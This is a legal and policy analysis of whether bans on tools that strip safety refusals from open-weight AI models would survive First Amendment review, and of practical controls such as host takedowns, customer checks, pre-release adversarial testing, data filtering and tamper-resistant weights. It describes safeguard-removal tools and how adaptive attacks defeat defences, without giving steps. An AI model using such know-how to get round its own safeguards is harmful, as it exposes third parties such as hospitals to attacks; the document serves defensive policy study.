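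Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by a group of senators for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models when someone misuses them. A person who removed a model's safeguards and then used it for a cyberattack would presumably be a user. Someone who removed the safeguards and only posted the result is not clearly a maker or a user, unless changing a model counts as making one.

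*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) finds that many AI proposals assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. The focus on developers reflects this assumption, which is roughly true of ChatGPT but false once strangers have copied and changed a model.

This assumption could matter a great deal under the House SAFE AI draft, which Hashim and colleagues report would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model, and the modified copy, running as an agent, damages a hospital's network without being told to. The hospital would argue that it was still the developer's model, and the developer would blame the modifier for the harmful behaviour. If the hospital won, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing weights,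 but if it lost, it would have to sue a modifier who might be anonymous, abroad or broke.

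## Would a ban on safeguard-removal tools survive in court?

No American law bans safeguard-removal tools, so no court has ruled on such a ban. If Congress passed one, publishers would challenge it under the First Amendment, and a judge would have to answer roughly these questions:

1. Does the First Amendment cover the banned act at all?
2. Does the law restrict the act because of what it communicates, or for another reason?
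3. Should the court therefore apply strict or intermediate scrutiny?
4. Does the law fit its purpose closely enough to pass that test?
5. Does it make people ask permission before they publish?
6. Can an ordinary person tell what it forbids?

Courts would almost certainly strike down a ban on publishing research papers about refusals and uphold a ban on advertising modified models to criminals. It is much harder to predict how they would rule on bans on posting a tool's source code, posting a modified model's weights or selling access to such a model.

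### Papers, source code and paid access

A paper that explains how models refuse is speech, even if a reader could use it to remove refusals. Two people became seriously ill after trusting a book about mushrooms, but in 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected their claim against its publisher because the book was "pure thought and expression". In the printable-gun case, the Third Circuit contrasted that book with aeronautical charts, which pilots rely on like a compass. A research paper resembles the mushroom book, since a reader has to understand it before doing anything with it.

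Whether a tool's source code counts as speech may depend on where the case is heard. In Ohio, a publisher could rely on *Junger*, in which the Sixth Circuit treated source code in general as speech. In New Jersey, the publisher would have to show under the Third Circuit's five-factor test that people use the code to communicate ideas. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) predicts that protection will depend on how "expressive" judges consider a program. Some programmers read and adapt Heretic's code, but most of its users presumably just run it.

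A later Supreme Court decision, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), makes it harder for governments to avoid the First Amendment by calling speech something else. A counsellor who only talked with her clients challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, and Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment. The justices ruled for her 8–1, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct "just because the State may call it that". But a removal tool changes a file as well as conveying information, so the decision helps someone who publishes a paper more than someone who publishes a tool.

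It may also help a company that sells access to a modified model, because its customers mostly receive text. Charging for speech doesn't remove its protection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI outputs are plainly expressive. But in May 2025, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*. Her early order left the question open.

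Someone who asks a chatbot about tax law wants information, whether a person or a model supplies it. That is hard to reconcile with some scholars' argument that a model's output has neither a speaker nor listeners with rights because the model has no intention to communicate. The government has a better argument when the model runs as an agent that breaks into networks, because the government can then regulate what the service does without regulating what it tells customers.

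### Are model weights speech?

No American court appears to have decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it generally isn't. He points out that anyone who knows basic Python programming can follow a toy model's source code, but even an expert can't interpret its weights by reading the list of numbers. He argues that people use weights to make a machine produce replies, not to express ideas to each other. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree and classify sharing weights as conduct.

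A publisher could answer that weights are information. In a 2011 case about pharmacy records, the Supreme Court wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. Defense Distributed relied on that remark to defend its gun files, but the Third Circuit replied that the 2011 decision hadn't depended on it. The Supreme Court had struck down the pharmacy-records law because it targeted marketing messages the state disliked.

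A comparison with music is more promising. Nobody can read a digital music file either, but the First Amendment protects it because of what people hear when they play it. Rozenshtein accepts a similar point about video games, writing that the government couldn't ban the sale of a game even if its object code isn't speech. He thinks AI is different because most users run closed models or reach models through the cloud, so they don't need the weights. That is a good answer for someone who wants help with an essay, but a poor one for people whose lawful questions every hosted model refuses. Those people are unusually likely to want a modified model.

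Advocates raised First Amendment concerns in a 2024 Commerce Department consultation on open models. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both publishing and using these models. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, more cautiously said the government might need to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment.

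### Refusals as an editorial choice

Developers can also claim that refusals are their own speech. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, points out that Anthropic's employees write a constitution of values and train Claude to follow it. He compares this with a 2023 Supreme Court case about a designer who didn't want to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. The Court treated her websites as "pure speech" even though she sold them. JD Supra's *Exploring First Amendment and Editorial Judgment Protections for Large Language Models* likens fine-tuning (retraining a model on extra examples) to an editor's decisions about what to include.

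If training a model to refuse is an editorial act, the government would have trouble ordering Anthropic to change what Claude declines to discuss. But the First Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't bar users from removing those refusals, just as it doesn't bar a newspaper subscriber from writing in the margin a story the editor left out. Removing a refusal is presumably an editorial act too, so a ban on removal would make the government enforce one private editor's choices against another's.

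In 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, including questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and published the result. A ban on removing refusals of every kind would have made that release illegal. Congress could exempt the removal of refusals about politics, but then the ban would depend on the subject a model refuses to discuss, which would invite strict scrutiny.

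The editorial argument is weaker for a tool that removes every refusal automatically. Perplexity chose particular subjects and decided how the model should handle them, while someone who runs Heretic may make a single choice and never look at the thousands of replies it affects. Heretic's author, Weidmann, called the result an "answering machine". That label helps present the tool as neutral, but it makes the output harder to defend as anyone's editorial judgment.

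### What would the ban be aimed at?

If the First Amendment covers an act, the test a court applies depends largely on why the government restricts it. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that are "content based". Under the Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a law is content based if its text singles out speech by topic, message, function or purpose, or if the text looks neutral but the government can't justify the law without referring to what the speech communicates.

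The government would compare a removal tool to DeCSS. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld the order against posting that program, reasoning that the law targeted what the code did to a DVD, not any idea the code expressed. A ban on removal tools would similarly target what the tools do to a model.

DeCSS let people copy films, and the harm to the studio did not depend on a film's content. The harm from a modified model, however, often comes from the words a person reads, such as instructions for a bomb or a script for a scam. A court could therefore conclude that the government wants to ban the tool because of what models will write without their refusals, and apply strict scrutiny.

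Congress could reduce this risk by aiming the law at models that carry out cyberattacks, which do damage even if no one reads the output. This would be harder with terrorism, where the main worry is the advice a model gives. If legislators also complained about offensive jokes or political misinformation, they would give challengers evidence that they wanted to suppress ideas.

Justice Elena Kagan's concurring opinion in *Chiles* gives the government some support. She wrote that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny of content-based laws when they raised no real concern that officials were censoring disfavoured ideas. A law limited to working instructions for mass murder might qualify for that relaxed scrutiny. But only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Kagan's opinion, and Gorsuch's opinion for the Court kept strict scrutiny as the general rule.

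### How much the 2025 rulings help the government

Two decisions in 2025 made intermediate scrutiny easier for governments to satisfy. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the app to separate from its Chinese owner or lose essential services in the United States. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data about the app's 170 million American users.

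TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, since it had better ways to spy. The Supreme Court did not require proof that China had already demanded it. The Court gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and accepted a reasonable inference from the evidence. It also allowed Congress to deal with one app and leave others alone.

In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The majority reasoned that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and that the checks burden adults only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. It rejected the objections that other methods would protect children better and that children could find similar material elsewhere. Justice Kagan dissented because she thought the law burdened adults'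 access to protected speech based on its content, and so required strict scrutiny (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*).

These rulings weaken several arguments that a toolmaker would naturally make: that the government should punish criminals instead, that thousands of modified models are already available, and that models with their safeguards intact also answer many dangerous questions. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method or solve the whole problem. Under strict scrutiny, the same arguments would probably defeat the ban. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Paxton* that strict scrutiny serves its purpose only if it is almost always fatal to a law.

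Neither the TikTok ruling nor *Paxton* guarantees that a ban would survive. The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of the TikTok decision, which involved a foreign adversary and a national security judgment by Congress. A state that banned removal tools could not expect the same deference. *Paxton* rested on a long-standing power to keep obscene material from children, and there is no comparable tradition of regulating software that removes AI safeguards.

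The government would also have to show that its ban did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. An exception for security testing and research would help. Without one, the ban would restrict people who study refusals in order to strengthen them, and the government would struggle to explain how restricting that work improved safety.

### Speech that helps someone commit a crime

The First Amendment protects a person who argues that violence is justified, unless he is inciting imminent violence that is likely to occur. It gives much less protection to someone who deliberately helps with a particular crime. Instructions for the general public are harder to judge, and the best-known ruling on them concerns a manual for contract killers.

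In 1993 James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, at the request of the woman's former husband. Perry had followed advice in *Hit Man*, a book from Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. A trial judge dismissed the suit on First Amendment grounds, but the Fourth Circuit allowed it to continue in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). MTSU's *Hit Man Manual* explains that the appeals court distinguished the abstract teaching of violence, which the First Amendment protects, from preparing people to commit it.

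According to Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, Paladin formally conceded that it had intended the book to train professional murderers, and argued that the First Amendment protected such instruction anyway. That concession made the case unusually easy for the relatives. A toolmaker who wanted to help security testers, or who objected to AI companies deciding what people may ask, would make no such concession. The relatives' claim also never reached a jury. IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* recounts that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a trial, and Paladin withdrew the book.

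Congress wrote a similar requirement of intent into a 1999 law on bomb-making instructions, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code. It covers teaching someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, as well as distributing information about how to do so. A person commits the offence in either of two situations:

- He intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
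- He gives it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. In 2020 Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who had shared bomb-making instructions online, received 30 months after pleading guilty, so no court had to decide a First Amendment challenge. A chemistry teacher could lawfully explain the same reactions to a class, because she wouldn't intend her students to use them for violence.

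The law probably doesn't cover a removal tool, because the tool contains no information about explosives. It changes a model, which might then supply that information to someone who asks. Ordinary accomplice law could apply to a person who gives a modified model to a fraudster to help with a planned fraud. But knowing that some strangers will misuse a product usually doesn't make its supplier an accomplice. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to hold American gunmakers responsible as accomplices for sales to traffickers.

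A ban on advertising for crime would be the easiest for the government to defend. *Chiles* confirms that strict scrutiny doesn't apply to rules against promoting the sale of contraband, because that speech is closely tied to a crime. An advertisement that offers a modified model for robbing pensioners would get no more protection. But advertising a model as having "no refusals" is not an offer to commit a crime. Neither is advertising it "for offensive security work", which is often lawful.

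| Act | Does the First Amendment cover it? | Would a ban survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper on the technique | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Posting a tool's source code | Yes under *Junger*; under the Third Circuit's test, only if people use it to express ideas | Probably, if the ban targets the tool's function and exempts research |
| Posting a modified model's weights | Undecided | Probably, unless the court thinks the ban targets what the model says |
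| Selling hosted access | Undecided, but customers receive text | Uncertain for a chatbot; more likely for an agent that carries out attacks |
| Advertising any of these for crime | No, if the advertisement proposes a crime | Almost certainly |

A seller of hosted access is the easiest target for enforcement because it has an address and customers, but it may have a stronger free speech claim than someone who posts a file of numbers.

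### Three ways to write the law

Suppose Congress considered three versions of a ban:

1. Nobody may publish software that can remove refusal behaviour from an AI model without a government licence.
2. Nobody may distribute a tool primarily designed to remove refusal behaviour from an AI model.
3. Nobody may supply a tool for altering an AI model with intent that it help someone commit a serious crime.

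The table shows how they apply to a dedicated removal tool like Heretic, a general fine-tuning library, and code from interpretability research, which studies how models work internally.

| Version | Dedicated removal tool | Fine-tuning library | Interpretability code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence, although most uses are harmless | Needs a licence if it can switch refusals off |
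| Design ban | Illegal | Legal, although people can remove refusals with it | Possibly illegal, although its authors want to understand refusals |
| Intent offence | Legal unless the supplier intends a serious crime | Legal unless the supplier intends a serious crime | Legal unless the supplier intends a serious crime |

**The licence** covers far too much, because almost any software that can retrain a model can weaken its refusals. It is also a prior restraint, so it would face the objections that defeated the encryption licence in *Bernstein*, although the court later withdrew that opinion. If Congress added deadlines and quick review by a judge, a licence for finished tools might survive, especially in a court that considered them purely functional. A licence for research code published with a paper probably would not.

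The government has stopped the publication of dangerous technical information before, though not for long. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?* cites a State Department spokesman who said the Justice Department had advised settling with Defense Distributed in 2018 because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds. A licence requirement for AI research code would be harder to defend than the one for gun files.

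**The design ban** has the best precedent among laws that would cover a tool like Heretic. Its wording resembles section 1201, which survived intermediate scrutiny in *Corley*. But it would not cover anyone who removed safeguards with a general-purpose library, and a toolmaker could try to avoid it by adding other features and calling the program a model editor.

Research code causes the opposite problem. Scientists who think they have found the part of a model that produces refusals can test the idea by switching that part off. A ban that defined removal tools by what they do would cover their code, even though they wrote it for research. Congress could require an outward sign of criminal purpose, as the German constitutional court did in interpreting Germany's hacking-tool offence, but the ban would then no longer cover a tool written for general use.

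The design ban could also be too vague. The Third Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge to New Jersey's gun-file law because what a file can do is a question of fact, unlike laws that make guilt depend on "wholly subjective judgments". If Congress defined a refusal as declining a request that the developer considers harmful, a programmer would have to guess what the company considers harmful, which might change with the next release. Congress could instead set a measurable threshold, such as a large fall in refusals on a published set of test prompts. That would be clearer, but ordinary retraining can also weaken refusals by accident, so guilt would still need to depend on what the programmer intended.

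**The intent offence** is the most likely to survive. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law against encouraging illegal immigration after reading it to cover only people who deliberately solicit or help with specific unlawful acts. A ban on supplying a tool for a serious crime would fit that reasoning, and it wouldn't matter much whether the tool counted as speech.

The same requirement would exclude most removal tools, because a programmer who posts one publicly, without caring who uses it, intends no particular crime. The offence could apply to a member of a cybercrime forum who sends a removal tool to someone who wants help making scam calls. Congress could make such cases easier to prove by copying the second part of the bomb-making law, so that knowing about the recipient's plan would be enough. Neither version would remove a free tool from the internet if its author had stayed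 out of such conversations.

### How European law differs

European courts would spend less time deciding whether a removal tool is speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for aims such as preventing crime. Judges usually accept that the article applies and then ask whether the restriction is proportionate.

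The European Court of Human Rights took this approach in 2013 to two founders of the Pirate Bay, whom Sweden had convicted of assisting copyright infringement. It accepted that running a file-sharing site was a way of imparting information, but rejected their complaint because it found the convictions justified. A government defending a ban on removal tools could use the same reasoning and cite a stronger interest than protecting film and music sales.

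Article 10 doesn't forbid prior restraints either, although the court examines them with particular care. In 1991 it considered British orders that had stopped newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. It found the orders acceptable at first, but not after the book had appeared in the United States and the information was no longer secret. The publisher of a removal tool could argue that a ban is also pointless once copies are widely available. The government would reply that, unlike a secret that has already been published, a tool can do more harm with each new user.

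## Which controls on safeguard removal could work in practice?

A ban on safeguard-removal tools could survive a court challenge and still stop hardly anyone from using them. Whether a control works depends largely on the technology, including how easily people can copy it and whether they need anything scarce to use it.

| Property | Encryption software | DeCSS | Printable gun files | Safeguard-removal tools |
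|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Very easy | Very easy | Very easy | Very easy for the tool, slower for a large model |
| Ease of rebuilding from published knowledge | Easy for a good programmer with a textbook | Easy once the method was public | Harder: the Liberator took eight months | Easy: the research has been public since 2024 |
| Need for a scarce physical part | None | None | A printer, ammunition and, for better guns, some metal parts | None for small models, costly chips for strong ones |
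| Visibility of use | Outsiders could see scrambled traffic but not read it | Low, unless someone shared the film | Low until police recover a gun | Low at home, higher on a company's servers |
| Size of lawful demand | Enormous | Moderate: Linux users, people backing up discs | Small: mostly hobbyists | Uncertain: security testers, researchers, annoyed customers |

A law that covers only removal tools would have little effect on anyone who can remove refusals with general retraining software. Controls on strong models and the companies that run them are more likely to work.

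### Small tools and large models

A removal tool is a small program, but the model it alters can be huge. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the file takes up 640 gigabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts that to 160 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, but this is still ten times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Running the model at a useful speed takes several data-centre graphics cards, which typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

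Size does little to stop people from copying the model. A 100-megabit connection can download 160 gigabytes in about three and a half hours. The hardware is a more serious obstacle, though people can rent it by the hour. A renter needs an account and a way to pay, so the rental company at least knows the customer exists.

Small modified models run on ordinary laptops and comply with harmful requests about as often as larger ones. But a model that complies with a request for help with a difficult cyberattack may not be capable of helping. For now, the most capable models need the most powerful hardware, although small models keep improving.

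AI also differs from DVDs because someone has to remove the safeguards from each new model. DeCSS kept working on every disc already sold, but AI developers release new models every few months. Removal may not take long. According to the law firm Akerman, Heretic's creator told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Still, each release gives the developer another chance to make removal harder.

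AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025, before the gap narrowed to the four to seven months reported in July 2026. During that gap, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws that an open model with its safeguards removed will be able to find later. A control that delays attackers by a few months can therefore be worth having, provided that someone fixes the flaws in that time.

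### What GitHub and Hugging Face allow

GitHub, which hosts Heretic, bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, such as by delivering malware to victims. But it allows "dual-use" code and supports posting exploits and malware for research. If attackers abuse such code very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in. GitHub says these restrictions are temporary where feasible and are not meant to permanently remove any particular dual-use code from the site.

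GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) explains the company's reasoning. Security researchers study exploit code to build tools that detect malware, and removing the code would take that knowledge away from them too. GitHub wanted to treat AI tools similarly.

GitHub's rule on AI tools prohibits projects that are designed for, or encourage, making child sexual abuse material, violent extremist content, or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, looking at its configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and at the help its maintainers give users. A general tool for removing safeguards would probably pass if its documentation were neutral, but it might not if its author answered questions about how to make abuse images with it.

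Hugging Face's policy looks stricter. It prohibits content designed to damage or break into systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Read broadly, the second ban could cover almost any model that is good at programming.

Hugging Face has left thousands of modified models on its site. Stokel-Walker reports that the version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in early October was named for its purpose, offensive cyber work. In November, the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed to anyone who accepted some conditions. Other uploaders were openly advertising models for offensive hacking, and Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one model.

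If the company judges a model by its label, an uploader can comply by choosing a less suggestive name. The rule would still have some use, because people searching for a hacking model would be less likely to find it.

Hugging Face also has a rule that could be applied much more broadly than it has been so far. Before uploading a model, users must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to the wording captured by ConductAtlas. Hugging Face changed its terms after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned that Australians were misusing models from the site to make such images. If Hugging Face doesn't enforce the new terms, eSafety can take action, including seeking penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

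Someone who strips every refusal from a text model and uploads it has arguably increased, rather than minimised, the risk that it will write terrorist propaganda. The regulator was concerned about sexual images, but the wording would support removing a much wider range of modified models. Hugging Face could remove them without any new law.

### What a takedown would achieve

A fall in downloads can be a poor measure of success, as the invented numbers below illustrate. Suppose 1,000 people want a modified model for a harmful purpose, and the main host removes every copy.

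| What people do when the search fails | Number | Share who would cause serious harm | Expected number who would | Effect of the takedown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 700 | 0.1% | 0.7 | Denied |
| Find a copy elsewhere that evening | 250 | 1% | 2.5 | Delayed by hours |
| Strip a model themselves | 50 | 10% | 5 | Almost none |

The takedown keeps 70% of these people from getting a model. But it stops only 0.7 of the 8.2 expected to cause serious harm, or about 9%, because the most dangerous people are also the most persistent. The rest only have to search harder.

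If all 1,000 were equally likely to cause harm, the takedown would prevent 70% of it. That assumption may be more accurate for harassment, which takes little planning, than for an attack on a hospital's network. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar distinction to Stokel-Walker. He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering everyone models without safeguards.

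A host has to find the models before it can remove them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a method that identified more than 11,000 uncensored models by starting from a small known set and tracing links to other models and datasets, such as which ones developers had merged, compressed or retrained. A host could use such links as well as names and descriptions, though it would still have to check for mistakes. Uploaders could hide where a model came from, but hiding a model from the host would also hide it from many of the people searching for it.

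Models removed from one host can also reappear on another. In 2025 the AI image site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models that imitated real people. 404 Media reported that Civitai gave uploaders some warning, and that its users organised an archive and re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face. The ban did little more than move the models to another site. Takedowns work better when the large hosts act together and without notice, though the lack of notice also makes it harder for legitimate researchers to object in time.

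Very large models are the best candidates for takedown. A copy of Heretic costs almost nothing to host, but 1,000 downloads of a 160-gigabyte model generate 160 terabytes of traffic. File-sharing networks can spread that load among users, as the Pirate Bay did for films, but downloads may be slow and users have to trust that nobody has tampered with the file.

### Checks on paid services

A company that runs a modified model on its own servers knows who pays and can see what they ask. It could verify its customers, keep records of suspicious requests and cut off people who misuse the model. The startup Abliteration applies few of these checks to the content of its customers' requests. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that the company launched a cheaper model, based on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, in October 2026 and advertised "zero input/output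 retention". If a customer used the service to plan an attack, the police might later find a payment record but no record of the conversation.

Companies have reasonable grounds for not keeping conversations. A security tester may paste in a client's passwords or the details of an unfixed flaw, and a database of these would attract thieves. A law could allow for this by requiring companies to screen requests automatically as they arrive and to keep only the flagged ones, for a limited time. Companies would also have to know enough about their customers for the records to be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

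Registration would stop some careless criminals and give investigators somewhere to start, but it won't stop a patient criminal from setting up a plausible company.

Liability could give sellers a reason to take the checks seriously. A seller could be liable if it skipped required checks or kept serving a customer after credible warnings. California's law on deepfake pornography takes a similar approach to companies that keep supplying such sites. Making a seller pay for every crime its customers commit would probably close the business, including the part that serves legitimate testers. Even under the narrower rule, a hospital suing the seller would have to prove that the attacker used the service. That would be difficult if the seller had kept no records, so the law could treat missing records as evidence against the seller.

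Australia's action against "nudify" services is a useful test of this kind of control. In September 2025 eSafety warned a British company whose services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and by November the company had withdrawn them from the country. eSafety says the services later returned under a new owner, with mandatory age checks. Three other services also withdrew after enforcement action, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*.

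The regulator got results within months, and the returning services had at least some safeguards. But services that withdrew from Australia could still operate elsewhere, and visit counts for the named services don't measure how many users went to a competitor. A country that regulated hosted text models would face the same problem. Its own companies would comply, some foreign ones would block its residents, and others would ignore the rules.

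Companies that rent out computing power could also check customers who want enough of it to run the largest models. They would then know who had rented the machines, but to find out whether a model still refused harmful requests, they would have to inspect customers' files, and banks and hospitals would have good reason to object.

### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

The original developer can act before it releases the weights. Testing is its least controversial option, but many developers measure how often a model refuses, which matters little if users can remove its refusals in minutes. It is more important to measure what the model can do once they are removed.

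A proper test would therefore include modifying the model as an attacker might. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI retrained copies of it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that they still performed worse than its closed model o3. This was reassuring about gpt-oss in 2025, but each new model needs its own test.

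Governments can run tests too, but often only after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had released the weights, when copies could no longer be recalled. CAISI found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its performance on safeguards and security was mixed.

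Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The safeguards still turned out to be easy to remove, but the delay may have helped because the partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own products before attackers had it. Two weeks is little time to fix many flaws, though, and some hospitals take far longer to install updates.

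Casper and colleagues also discuss stronger forms of staged release, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers while the rest runs on the user's computer. The developer could then watch for misuse before releasing the whole model. But splitting the model slows it down, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers could remove dangerous material from the training data instead of training the model to withhold it. The model would then never learn the material, so a removal tool would have nothing to uncover.

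In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. They then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining (each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples), covering 300 million tokens of text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

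These are the best results so far for any defence of this kind, but Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, are frank about the limits:

- A model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when someone supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.
- Filtering seems to work for large areas of science. It doesn't work well for simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or for some narrow topics.
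- OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so the details of the method matter.
- It is unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which rely on much of the same knowledge.

The last of these is a serious drawback, since hacking is the danger that has most worried officials in 2026. A model that had never learned how attackers exploit software would be a poor choice for protecting it. Biology is a more promising case. Most people don't need an AI model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous, and the few scientists who do could use a closed model with customer checks.

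Supplying the model with the missing information is also less useful to an attacker who doesn't know which papers to look for. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had properly tested how well a model that lacks the knowledge but has a search engine compares with one trained on the subject.

### Weights that resist tampering

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguards harder to remove. They often report that a defence survived hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and many ordinary ones failed within dozens. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

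Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that multiplies an attacker's work by 100 won't deter many people if that work originally cost 50 cents.

A defence published in September 2026 was designed specifically against automated removal. Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University developed Decoy Direction Optimization, which edits a finished model's weights before release. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, gives their results for Llama 3:

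| Attack | Success rate without the defence | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard removal method | 85% | 1.8% |
| Heretic | 88.7% | 18% |
| An attacker who adapts to the defence | Not given | Up to 65% |

The defence kept the standard attack's success rate below 10% across six model families. It took about two minutes to apply on one data-centre graphics card and used 30 to 450 times less compute than defences that involve retraining. The best retraining defence did slightly better against the adaptive attacker, limiting its success rate to 58%.

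The 65% figure matters more than the 1.8% because anyone can download a stripped copy once one skilled person has made it, so a defence has to hold against the best attacker. Developers of removal tools will presumably update them too. All the figures come from the researchers' own tests. The method targets one family of attacks, and someone who simply retrained the model on examples of compliance might get around it. It also made some models refuse more harmless requests.

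Tamper resistance would still be worth using. If a new release resisted the popular removal tools for a few weeks, casual users would have to wait and defenders would have a little more time. But it would be a mistake to approve the release of a dangerous model because it had this protection.

### Controlling what a criminal does next

A modified model only gives advice or runs software. A person who wants to build a bomb still needs chemicals, and governments can monitor who buys them. Since 2021, EU law has barred members of the public from buying concentrated forms of several ingredients for explosives without a licence, and sellers have had to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. These checks apply whether the buyer learned the recipe from a modified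 model, an unmodified one or a book, much as the rule on gun kits applied to any buyer of pistol parts.

Controls on materials work badly if the materials are widely available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon using such materials. Checks on DNA orders are also only as good as the least careful supplier's, since a buyer can try several.

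For cyberattacks, the equivalent of controlling chemicals is fixing software flaws quickly. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and Wright reports that businesses and governments took sites offline while they installed the fix. A patched site is safe from that attack whichever model the attacker uses. Lawfare argues that governments should concentrate on this sort of defence, because trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That is probably right for the most skilled attackers but less convincing for the rest, since a small clinic can't improve its security as fast as a new model can spread.

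Prosecutors can use ordinary criminal law against people who misuse modified models without a new legal definition of a refusal or a removal tool. A fraudster who uses a modified model at home still has to contact victims and collect their money, which leaves evidence. Criminal law is weakest against people who have little reason to fear punishment, such as a hacker in a country that won't extradite him or a terrorist who expects to die. If someone used a model to cause a pandemic, punishing them afterwards would do little to limit the harm.

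### Should developers have a duty to act?

Supporters of duties on developers point out that nobody can recall published weights. Hosts, sellers and the police can act only once copies exist, while the developer can act earlier by testing the model, filtering its training data or deciding not to release it. Critics reply that no developer can guarantee how strangers will use a model, so a duty to prevent misuse would end open-weight publication and leave the market to a few companies with closed models.

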